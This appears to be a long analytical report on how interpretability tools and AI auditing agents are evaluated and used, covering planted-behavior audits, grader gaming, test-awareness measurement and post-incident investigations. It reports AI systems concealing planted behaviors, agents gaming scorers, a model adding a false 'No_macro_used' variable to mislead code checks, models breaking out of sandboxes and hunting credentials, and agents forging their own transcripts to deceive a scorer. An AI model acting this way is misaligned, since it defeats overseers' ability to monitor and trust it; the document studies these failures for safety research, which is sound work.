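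Letting people ask questions worked better than showing them a fixed set of rules. Six more law students could explore the bail model through interactive software, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted it. With so few students, the 95% interval for that share runs from under 1% to 64%, but lower trust makes sense, because students who saw the fixed rules had no way to discover that race was missing from them. The test box on Neuronpedia lets visitors run similar checks, if they think of the right sentence to type.

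Lincroft and colleagues put each caveat next to the result it concerns because they think people won't read a warning kept somewhere else. They didn't test this choice separately. A team could also borrow Bainbridge's idea of regular practice by adding 20 wrong labels to the 200 that a reviewer checks in a month. If the reviewer catches 12 of them, the team can estimate the catch rate at around 60% (with an interval from 36% to 81%). The reviewer also gets practice at finding faults that would otherwise turn up too rarely to learn from.

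Kim and colleagues' proposal to show the snippets before the label also remains untested. A simple test would be to give non-specialists a set of features, some with wrong labels, and randomly assign each person to see either the label or the snippets first. If 50% of people catch a wrong label when they see it first and 70% catch it when they see the snippets first, about 90 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Xuan and colleagues paid 200 online participants £2.75 each, and at that rate paying 180 people would cost about £500.

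## Experiments with AI agents that run the tools

If people lack the time or skill to check the output of interpretability tools, AI agents could do it for them. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it run software, read the results and decide what to do next. Unlike Bainbridge's operators, an agent doesn't lose attention after half an hour. But when one agent runs the tools, interprets the output and writes the conclusion, people won't see where a tool went wrong unless they read the agent's log.

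### One investigation, step by step

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) describe an agent they built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to explain circuits that other researchers have already located. One such circuit lets the small model GPT-2 complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It consists of 18 attention heads, which move information from one token to another, and the agent has to work out what each head does. The agent starts with 20 example prompts and some ready-made results, then works in a repeating cycle.

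1. The agent reads the results of its latest experiments.
2. It writes down three to five hypotheses that could explain them.
3. It chooses the next experiments, gives a reason for each, and specifies the tool and the prompts.
4. An outside program runs the tools, such as the logit lens or activation patching, and returns the output.

The cycle ends when the agent submits a final hypothesis with a summary of its evidence. The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds for each part of a circuit, and made 6,382 calls in all. The same language model then grouped the parts by their descriptions, without running anything further.

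An agent can write its own prompts, which a fixed pipeline such as Delphi does not do. For example, the agent tested whether one head responded only to giving by trying the prompt "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to".

### Agreement with published answers

To grade the agent, Haklay and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 match its explanations to those in the papers that first described the circuits. The agent seemed competitive with the human experts, but so did a much simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed batch of results and explained each part in a single pass. The agent's extra experiments did not consistently help.

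The researchers also found that agreement with a published answer is a poor test, because some published answers are doubtful. One paper called a head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. But on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that described this head correctly would be marked down for disagreeing with the paper.

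An agent can also match the published answer without doing the research. When the researchers asked Claude about the Mary and John circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed individual heads and their roles from memory. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the paper. On another task, tracking which object is in which box, Claude could guess an algorithm close to the published one. Researchers have studied only a few such circuits in depth, so there are few plausible answers.

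To separate memory from reasoning, the team scrambled the tool output by degrees. For a noise level α between 0 and 1, the agent received

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy changed little up to an α of about 0.7, then fell sharply for both systems. Both were therefore using the experimental results, because a system that relied only on memory would have done just as well with noise. Accuracy may have held steady at lower α because the real pattern was still visible through the noise, or because the systems filled the gaps from memory.

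Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published answer. An attention head has one part that determines which tokens it reads and another that determines what it copies from them. If two heads do the same job, swapping these parts between them should hardly change the model's predictions. The distance between two heads is

distance = ½(√J_read + √J_copy)

where J measures how far the model's predictions moved after each swap and is 0 if they did not move. For each head, let a be its average distance to the heads in its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The head's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), which is positive when it is closer to its own group.

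Average scores per circuit ranged from −0.28 to −0.18 for random groupings, from 0.02 to 0.21 for the experts' groupings, and from −0.13 to 0.07 for the agent's. The agent beat the single pass on two of five circuits, so its autonomy improved results little on this measure too. But the measure covers only the grouping, so a correct group with a wrong description would still score well.

### Audits of models with planted behaviors

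The correct answer to a test is more certain when researchers create it themselves. In an auditing game, they train a model to have a hidden behavior and see whether an auditor can find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, using 14 behaviors such as flattering the user, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing code that passes tests by cheating.

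The researchers planted each behavior in two ways, training some models on chat transcripts in which an assistant showed the behavior and others on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by supervised fine-tuning on examples of evasive answers or by a method called KTO, which also penalized examples of confessions. Combining 14 behaviors with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

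The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly cheap model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten predictions, and another language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behavior. Each combination of target and tool got 16 runs.

| Extra tool | Runs that found the behavior |
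|---|---|
| None, chat only | 35.5% |
| Target continues raw text, and a helper model writes many starting texts | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's side of the chat, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Target must begin its reply with chosen words, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
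| Steering vector for honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools reads or changes the target's activations. Among the interpretability tools, activation oracles and a steering vector made from confession prompts did best, each beating plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviors. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model. The honesty vector did harm because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

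The way the researchers trained the target affected the agent's success rate about as much as the tool the agent used. The table shows the average change in success rate with the five interpretability tools, compared with chat alone.

| How the behavior was planted | How the model learned to hide it | Change with interpretability tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised fine-tuning | +6.7 points (from 40.2% to 46.9%) |
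| Transcripts | Supervised fine-tuning | Less than 1 point either way |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 points |

A team that tested its tools only on models like those in the top row would have concluded that interpretability helps an auditor. On the hardest models, in the bottom row, nine of twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and the best added only 2.1 points. Nobody knows which row's models are most like one that learned to hide something during ordinary training.

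A tool's effect can also depend on the behavior being audited. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent audited 163 medical models for planted biases. All three interpretability tools helped it find biases about race, but steering lowered its success by 0.21 on biases about age. An engineer who uses one auditing package for all purposes would not see this difference.

### Evidence that the agent did not use

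Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that did well when tested alone often failed to help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations for it.

Agents often leave a good tool unused. In two thirds of its runs with the plain version of text continuation, the agent never called the tool. The helper model improved results largely by generating a wide range of inputs for the agent each time.

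A tool can also lead an agent to neglect better methods. The chat-only agent found a model's excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but an agent with Petri's reports found it in only 37. The second agent relied on the reports and questioned the target about a third as often. The reports did help with a model that gives in to users even when they are wrong, raising successes from 17 to 41 of 64.

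An agent may have the evidence and still miss the conclusion, which is the most troubling possibility for anyone who plans to automate an audit. On a model that cheats on coding tests, the SAE returned a feature about input and output formats in competitive programming, which is closely related to the planted behavior. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code but never checked for cheating. A person who read only the final report would conclude that the SAE had found nothing.

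Before getting these results, the researchers filtered the output of the SAE and the activation oracle in several stages, because the raw output was too long and noisy for the agent, and tuned the tools on 12 of the models. An agent connected directly to a public feature dictionary would presumably do worse. The researchers also think stronger agents may use tools better, and Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available.

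### When asking the model would have been enough

An auditor with an interpretability tool usually talks to the model as well, so if the audit succeeds, the reason may be the conversation rather than the tool. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder and presents an experiment that controls for it.

One experiment used 720 copies of a small Gemma model, trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. A model might, for example, say yes only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Each input had ten fields, and the rule used between one and four of them. Some models learned to explain their real rule, some learned no explanation, and others learned to give a confident but false explanation that cited unrelated fields. An agent saw ten decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's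 other decisions.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let Y be the model's decision on a new input X, D the ten decisions, V the model's own explanation and W the tool's output. Even for an ideal predictor, the gain in accuracy from W is at most

√(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I measures how much W reveals about Y beyond what D, V and X already reveal. If the tool only repeats what is in the conversation, I is zero and the tool can't help, however impressive its output looks.

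When the models explained themselves honestly, asking them worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based methods, which measure how much a small change to each input field would move the decision, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues' analysis suggests this is because the output of these three tools mostly reflected which fields were in the prompt and their values, not which fields determined the answer.

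This test favors the tools in one way because a rule about a few named fields is far simpler than a real model's motives. But the tools might have done better with a larger budget of experiments, and each agent saw the output of only one method.

### What planted behaviors cannot show

Planted behaviors give an experiment a known answer, but they may be unusually easy to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) by using seven training methods to plant the same three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, so that a stronger quirk couldn't explain why one model was easier to read.

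Results still differed widely depending on how the model was trained to have the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 41.1% of cases on average. The average fell to 16.3% when a new model learned the quirk only by imitating the outputs of one of these models. It was 10.8% when the researchers worked the quirk into a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural behavior might arise. The ranking of training methods changed from one quirk to another and from one base model to another. Most of the best results also required comparing the altered model with its original, which the developer of a new frontier model usually doesn't have.

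Szablewski and colleagues used models of about a billion parameters and quirks unrelated to safety, so their results do not give a success rate for natural deception in a large model. But they show that the success rate on one set of planted behaviors does not reliably predict the rate even on another planted set.

The success rates in *AuditBench*'s auditing games also don't measure how often an agent would report a hidden behavior in a model that has none, because every model in the benchmark has one planted in it. A run counts as a success if any one of the agent's ten predictions is right, so the other nine can be wrong. Some predictions scored as wrong could be true, since Llama may have quirks that nobody planted. Including a few unaltered models among the 56 as null models would have made it possible to measure the false positive rate.

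### Behaviors that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test explanations of natural behavior. Its pipeline looks for odd responses to real user conversations, and an agent then edits the prompt to find out what caused them. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min) and gave the wrong range for its output in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, which showed that the original names had caused it.

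Each such experiment yields a claim that an edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers kept claims as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it moved the rate by 15 or less. A second agent then read the conversation and the claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. A good explanation of the behavior should make this estimate easier. Some agents could call an interpretability tool up to five times.

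The table shows the AUROC for three predictors on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

None of the tools improved the agents' performance. Most of the differences were tiny, but Gemini did much worse with the natural language autoencoder (NLA) and somewhat worse with the SAE. The researchers tried more tool calls, more token positions and better prompts, and repeated the test on a second target model, but found no gain. This evidence is stronger because it comes from people with a stake in the tools. Karvonen helped develop activation oracles, and Ong and another team member worked on the NLA.

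The agents did pay attention to the tools. The NLA changed Opus's answer on 16% of the claims where the edit mattered, usually toward "no effect", so accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on those claims and rose from 74% to 81% on claims where the edit did nothing. The NLA's explanations often mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but described one as causing the other for only 3 of 479 true claims.

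In one example, Gemma received a request about streamers on Twitch, a video site, and filled in the channel name "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The NLA's explanations referred to famous streamers, and xQc is one. The agent that had these explanations concluded that the default setting was irrelevant, whereas the agent that had only the conversation noticed that the name appeared nowhere else.

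This test excludes tools that intervene on the model, such as steering and activation patching, because using them would come close to running the experiment. It also covers only behaviors that a change to the prompt can explain, and anyone who can change the prompt doesn't need the tool. Karvonen and colleagues see the result as a warning about harder questions that no simple prompt edit can answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it privately suspected it was being tested.

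The researchers also question the idea that these tools are valuable mainly for suggesting hypotheses. They described the stray Russian replies from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. The actual cause, mismatched training data, was among the first three guesses in all ten attempts by Opus 4.1 and in six of ten by Opus 4.5. The researchers knew the answer when they wrote the descriptions, which may have helped the models. Still, anyone who credits a tool with a discovery should compare its results with a list of guesses like these, which takes little effort to produce.

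### Chasing the score

An agent's behavior also depends on how its work is graded. After auditing 50 Delphi labels, Parkhamchuk and Payne built a labeling agent that could look at weak activations, write test sentences, steer the model and score its own drafts. On 27 features, the agent averaged 81.6% over three tests, compared with 83.8% for Delphi's labels, which were produced in a single pass.

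On feature 7, the agent ran five rounds of tests on four theories, then rephrased its label 45 times in a row for a 2% gain in score, without gathering new evidence. In other runs it found a correct label partway through, then kept revising it until it was worse. It seldom used the steering tool, which the researchers had built for features that concern the model's next word, because what it learned by steering didn't raise its score. A simple script that tried several styles of label and kept the highest-scoring one beat both the agent and Delphi.

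Parkhamchuk and Payne concluded that every approach they tried had drifted toward gaming the scorer. The agent did what its feedback rewarded. A user who saw only the final score would have had no reason to suspect that the label had stopped improving 45 drafts earlier.

### The circular check

The deeper problem is that language models often write the explanation, grade it and then use it. For example, the chatbot company's feature responds to step-by-step mixing instructions. The explainer is shown recipes and labels the feature "cooking". The scorer is shown more recipes and some random text, picks out the recipes and gives the label a high score. An agent sorting conversations then relies on the label and skips the one about toxic gas. None of the three models has checked the label against a conversation that would prove it wrong. The models may also share blind spots if they learned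 from similar data. A labeling model could even mislead its readers on purpose, and a check that relies on similar models might not reveal it.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports more encouraging results. Its agent proposes labels for a feature, tests each on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 that should not, and revises it up to four times. A revised label ranked best for about 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But language models help compute several of the seven measures behind this ranking, and the same model writes the original label, the revisions and the test texts.

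The comparison also gives the revisions more chances to win. If the original label competed against four equally good revisions, a revision would come first 80% of the time. The loop sometimes stops early, which lowers this figure, but we don't know how often, so the 64% to 83% can't show that revising helps. A fairer test would compare the original with only the final revision, on texts the agent had never seen.

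Testing explanations directly on the model under study avoids this circularity. Karvonen and colleagues reran the model on an edited prompt, and Haklay and colleagues swapped its parts. Language models still helped, for example by counting how often a behavior occurred, but whether an explanation passed didn't depend on their assessment of it.

### What agents do well

One argument for using agents is scale. One of Karvonen and colleagues' runs produced 1,736 investigations, each with roughly 10 to 15 experiments, for about $3,300 in fees for the investigating model. No team of people could test that many hypotheses at that price. The agents' experiments can also correct wrong labels. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent found that a feature responds to nouns about television, where Delphi had attributed its activation to the word "on". Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent found that a feature labeled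 as troubleshooting technology was responding to informal French. When two different labels fitted another feature about equally well, the agent reported both.

Some tools did help. On a model that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained to argue against AI regulation, the chat-only agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs, the agent with an SAE in 8, and the agent with activation oracles in 14. However, an agent succeeded in 15 runs with a tool that used a helper model and only forced the opening words of a reply. The researchers had tuned their tools on 12 models, including this one, so a new user may see smaller gains.

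An agent also leaves a complete record of its prompts, tool calls and stated reasons, which few human researchers do. A reviewer can look up the reason it gave for rejecting a hypothesis, and a short script can flag 45 rewordings in a row without an experiment. But the agent may leave out something that mattered. While analyzing the Mary and John circuit, Claude never mentioned that it knew the published answer, and Haklay and colleagues found out only because they asked it directly.

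## Where the tools are already in routine use

The agents in those experiments worked on models that nobody depended on, so a wrong answer did no damage. Anthropic's staff use the same kinds of tools to examine models the company is about to release and to investigate models that have broken into other people's computers. Anyone can use many of the tools through a website, and the interpretability company Goodfire sells them to AI developers and life scientists.

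### Audits before a release

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on tests of the model, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with" activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features as practical tools for investigating the model's behavior. Anthropic's audit of the model also used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), and the company now plans to make them a standard part of audits before release, according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*.

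NLAs are appealing because they are easy to read. Anthropic said in its announcement that SAEs and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves" because their outputs are complex. A specialist had to interpret them and might have noticed a mistake while doing so. Readers don't need a specialist to interpret an NLA's output, so this informal check can disappear.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend keeping a formal check. They use NLAs to suggest explanations, then test these with other methods, which may take more resources. They did this with the stray Russian replies and the rigged calculator in the Opus 4.6 audit.

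The audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, produced a finding that is harder to check. The instructions for one task ruled out macros, small scripts that automate steps. The model used one anyway and added a variable to its code, No_macro_used, set to true. Its written reasoning didn't mention a grader, but the NLA's explanations did, and one of them described the variable as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". Anyone who reads the code can see that the variable's value is wrong, but the evidence for the motive comes from the NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied awareness of graders further in the experiment with odd and even numbers. That experiment used a different model and an artificial prompt, so it can't confirm why Mythos Preview added the variable.

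| Finding | Model | Evidence from another method | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in the wrong language | Opus 4.6, early versions | Matching faults in the training data | Unclear |
| Ignored calculator result | Opus 4.6 | Attribution graph | Unclear |
| Unspoken suspicion of being tested | Opus 4.6 | Readings moved as expected in three comparisons, but nobody can observe the suspicion itself | Unclear |
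| False "no macro" variable | Mythos Preview | The code, for the false statement but not for the motive | Unclear; The Decoder attributes the limited release to cybersecurity concerns |

Anthropic also uses features to sort through transcripts in bulk. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, an automated pipeline flagged training transcripts in which features reached the 99th percentile of their strength. The flagged transcripts included strategic manipulation, attempts to bypass security, and rule-breaking accompanied by features for guilt.

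A cut-off like this can produce flags even when nothing is wrong. If the pipeline ranks each feature over the transcripts it is scanning, every feature will always flag about 1% of them. With 50 unrelated features, about 40% of transcripts would get at least one flag (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If Anthropic instead fixed the cut-off beforehand from ordinary text, the number of flags could rise and fall with the model's behavior, which would be more informative. In both cases a reviewer can check a flag by reading the transcript, but nobody reads the transcripts without flags, so any episodes the features miss go unnoticed.

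The same summary reports that steering the model with vectors for positive emotion made destructive actions more frequent, while vectors for negative emotion made them less frequent. A feature's name can therefore be misleading. A reviewer reassured by a strong positive feature would have been wrong, and only the steering experiment could have revealed the mistake.

Interpretability had a more explicit role when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment the model is supposed to stay inside. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. But the new model also expressed suspicion of being tested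 more often than earlier Claude models, so some of the improvement might have come from behaving better when it suspected a test. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes real-world behavior harder to predict. The company also draws on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability research, and it rated the risk of unsafe behavior in high-stakes situations as low. It is unclear how much the interpretability research contributed to that rating, or whether a bad result from it alone could have stopped the release.

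### Measuring an unspoken suspicion

In the Opus 4.6 audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already tried to measure how often a model suspects it is being tested without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript, as in the blackmail test described earlier, and had a language model grade the NLA's explanations. They counted a transcript as aware if even one explanation referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. The main difficulty was separating explanations that refer to a test from those that only describe a format, such as an exam question.

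By this measure, the model was aware of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, according to The Decoder, though its open mentions of a test stayed near zero in most. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports rates of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a public set of coding problems, and under 1% for conversations that claude.ai users had agreed to share.

The 26% depends partly on how many tokens the researchers sampled. Suppose each explanation has the same independent chance p of mentioning a test. With n explanations per transcript, the share of transcripts that count as aware is

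1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 50 tokens, a share of 26% corresponds to a probability of about 0.6% per token. The same probability would have given a share of about 6% with ten tokens and about 70% with 200. These figures are rough because mentions probably cluster in certain transcripts, but the 26% clearly doesn't directly measure how often the model thinks about tests. Comparing groups is sounder, as long as the researchers sample each group in the same way and the responses are of similar kinds.

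Transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, are a better comparison for coding problems than ordinary conversations are. The method flagged 2 of 50 internal Claude Code transcripts, or 4% (95% interval about 0.5% to 14%), so the rate on the coding benchmark still looks higher. The researchers found that both flagged transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations. The NLA had picked up testing as a topic, and the grader had counted it as a suspicion of being tested.

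This confusion could affect the main result too. The researchers compared evaluations with real traffic, rewrote evaluations to be more realistic, and steered the model's awareness of being tested. The readings changed as predicted each time, even in transcripts where the model hardly mentioned a test, and the researchers concluded that NLAs can detect unspoken awareness. But a realistic rewrite changes the text as well as whatever the model believes, so a tool that only paraphrased its input would pass that comparison. Steering is a better test because it can change the activations without changing the prompt. But the steering direction might represent tests as a subject, and an NLA could detect that even if the model didn't suspect it was being tested.

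### Investigations after break-ins

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models' prompts described a sealed simulation, but a mistake in the setup had left the machines connected to the internet. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents. It called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", as Forkast reported. (A harness is the software that runs a test.)

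In September, Anthropic revised this diagnosis. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the new account rests on three kinds of evidence. Anthropic resampled the transcripts, rerunning the model from the same point to see what it does on other attempts. It also analyzed activations and used "out-of-context probes", a phrase that may refer to test questions and not to classifiers trained on activations. Anthropic noted that it had already documented these types of failure, for example when Mythos Preview hunted for user credentials, and that they had become more severe. The count had grown to four incidents in seven runs, so the July review had either missed one or not covered it.

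This is the most consequential use of interpretability covered here, because it contributed to a company publicly changing its mind about whether its models had misbehaved. But resampling, which doesn't examine a model's internals, can also support such a change. The activation analysis may have been decisive, or it may only have matched the other evidence. Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, for an independent investigation that will initially last eight weeks. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

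Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute had reported on August 4. During the institute's testing, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so the original excuse of an accidental connection can't explain what it did.

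The investigators of a larger break-in that July apparently did not use interpretability tools. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR and the safety organization Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and a message board they had used. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them.

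METR had good reason to want evidence besides the transcripts. The agents had researched how to forge, edit or delete their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found small successful forgeries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out better ones. But it couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either, which would have ruled out most interpretability tools. Unless someone saved the activations at the time, an investigator has to run the model again on the saved text to recover them. If an agent has altered that text, the new run produces activations the model never had during the incident.

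Henry concludes that the model seemed unreadable because nobody read it. He also quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, who wrote that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act over long periods in complex environments. In this case a simpler tool might have been enough. OpenAI reported that its system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't running.

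### Anthropic's new priorities

For years, the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team was to understand models completely by breaking them into components. On December 3, 2026, the team announced that it now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Its current subjects include monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words, finding the causes of unwanted behavior, and basic research on how models think and generalize.

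One reason these tools are in routine use is the demand for investigations like those into the break-ins, which often require finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Another is that models' written reasoning may become less useful. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that read activations directly.

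The argument is sound, but acting on it makes the tools' errors more dangerous. While a model writes out its reasoning, a reviewer can compare an NLA's explanation with it. The comparison isn't conclusive, because models can omit things, but it can expose an obvious fabrication. If the model writes less, the reviewer loses this check just as the company comes to depend more on the NLA. Reviewers could still use training data, resampling and steering, but these take more work than reading a transcript.

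Lindsey places evaluation alongside deployment, so the team evidently considers the tools unfinished. But a goal of 6 to 18 months leaves other groups little time to test them. Outside researchers found several of the NLA weaknesses described earlier by testing versions that Anthropic had already released.

### OpenAI, Google and outside assessors

OpenAI's published methods depend more on behavior. *How we measure alignment* describes three approaches: fixed tests for known problems, observation of models in real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misconduct. The GPT-6.2 system cards cover behaviors such as getting around explicit denials, misleading users about obstacles, and carrying out unauthorized requests from other agents, all of which show up in what a model does or writes.

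OpenAI has also studied models' suspicion of tests without reading activations, by comparing how often models respect warnings in tests and in production. Models with high rates of "metagaming", OpenAI's term for reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. The researchers had expected the opposite. If an interpretability tool had detected that these models suspected a test, a reviewer might have wrongly assumed they were behaving better than they would in production. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in production, so the test was still somewhat useful for ranking them.

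Google uses interpretability more directly in its products. The simplest version of one team's probes for detecting cyberattack requests missed almost every long prompt, and the team redesigned them before Google put probes into Gemini.

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with the outside assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own platform to examine models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. The first assessments cover safeguards during training and internal use, and are meant to complement OpenAI's safety cases, its structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

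Goodfire therefore tests models with a product that it also sells. Its researchers probably know the product's weaknesses better than any customer does, but they have a commercial reason not to publicize them. The other three assessors have their own subjects to cover. Another team could test the product by running it on a model with a planted fault and on an unaltered copy.

### Neuronpedia and private copies

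Many more people can use such tools without joining an audit. Neuronpedia, a public site, marked the Jacobian lens and NLAs as new in its 2026 menu. In August it introduced an engine for running interpretability methods, which it described as fast, standardized and easy to use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues arranged for Neuronpedia to host NLAs for open models as part of their release, so people could use the method before outside groups had tested it.

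With standard software, maintainers can fix a mistake once for everybody, whereas hundreds of separate scripts would contain hundreds of separate bugs. Until they find the mistake, though, it affects every study that uses the software, and those studies will agree with one another.

The number of people involved is probably small. Similarweb, which estimates web traffic, ranked Neuronpedia about 1.17 millionth in April 2026. An average visit lasted 49 seconds and covered two pages. About 46% of visitors left after one page, and if those visits took no time, the others averaged about 91 seconds. This is enough to look up a label and perhaps try one sentence, but not to investigate a feature through several rounds of tests, as Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent did. The estimate doesn't show what visitors were doing, and some may have come for a single number.

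Web traffic also misses people who fetch labels by script, because a script never opens a page, and these people are the most likely to rely on labels without looking at them. Counts from GitHub, where Neuronpedia's code is public, give another partial view of use. In April 2026, Ecosyste.ms recorded 794 stars (a form of bookmark) and 98 copies of the code, but neither figure counts active users. It also listed 72 open issues, which can include feature requests as well as bugs, so the total doesn't show how many of the site's results were wrong.

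Private copies of a tool can miss corrections made to the public version. Neuronpedia lets anyone set up their own version in a few clicks, load their own data and keep it private, and it encourages startups to build on the code. Owners of these copies have to download updates to get the latest fixes. If an engineer sets up a copy for a project and then moves to another team, it may keep producing an error that the public site has already corrected. This could easily happen at the chatbot company, since its nightly job would keep running as long as nothing crashed.

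### Goodfire's other customers

Goodfire is the clearest example of interpretability as a business. Its product, Silico, has versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision. According to a company announcement carried by SVDaily, Goodfire raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation and has scientific partnerships with the Mayo Clinic, the Arc Institute and the company Prima Mente.

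In September 2026 Goodfire released probes for reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this behavior, and presents the probes as a way to detect it at scale while a model is running. A probe can be useful for this without showing that the model knows it is cheating. The signal might reflect that awareness, or it might reflect features of tasks that make cheating possible, such as access to an answer file. To tell these apart, a tester would need cases where the model has the same opportunity to cheat and doesn't take it.

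Goodfire also uses interpretability to change models. It says one of its methods halved hallucinations, or false statements, in a large language model. This claim is easier to test than a feature label because people can check whether a statement is true without access to the model's activations. If engineers train a model to lower a probe's score, they need a separate measure to check the improvement, because the model may have learned to avoid whatever the probe detects while still making false statements. A customer who buys both monitoring and training from one supplier should ask which measurements were kept out of the training.

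Goodfire applied interpretability to a Prima Mente model that analyzes epigenetic data, meaning chemical changes that affect how genes work without altering the DNA sequence. Goodfire says it identified a new class of biomarkers, or measurable signs, for Alzheimer's disease. It calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The funding announcement doesn't give the number of patients or an accuracy figure, and it doesn't describe a test on a second group.

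Such a test matters because a model can separate patients from healthy people for the wrong reason. Suppose the patients' blood samples came from one hospital and the healthy people's samples came from another that stored them differently. A feature that responds to storage would look like a sign of Alzheimer's, and an explainer might give it a convincing biological name. Researchers could detect the mistake by measuring the proposed marker in people from other hospitals and checking whether it predicts the disease better than age and existing tests do.

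When an interpretability tool suggests a marker, biologists can measure it in new patients without using the network again. If the marker works, it hardly matters whether the feature's label was accurate. Safety auditors can't do the same with a claim that a model privately suspected it was being tested, because they have no separate way to measure the suspicion. The danger in medicine is that people treat the suggested marker as a result before anyone has done the study in new patients.

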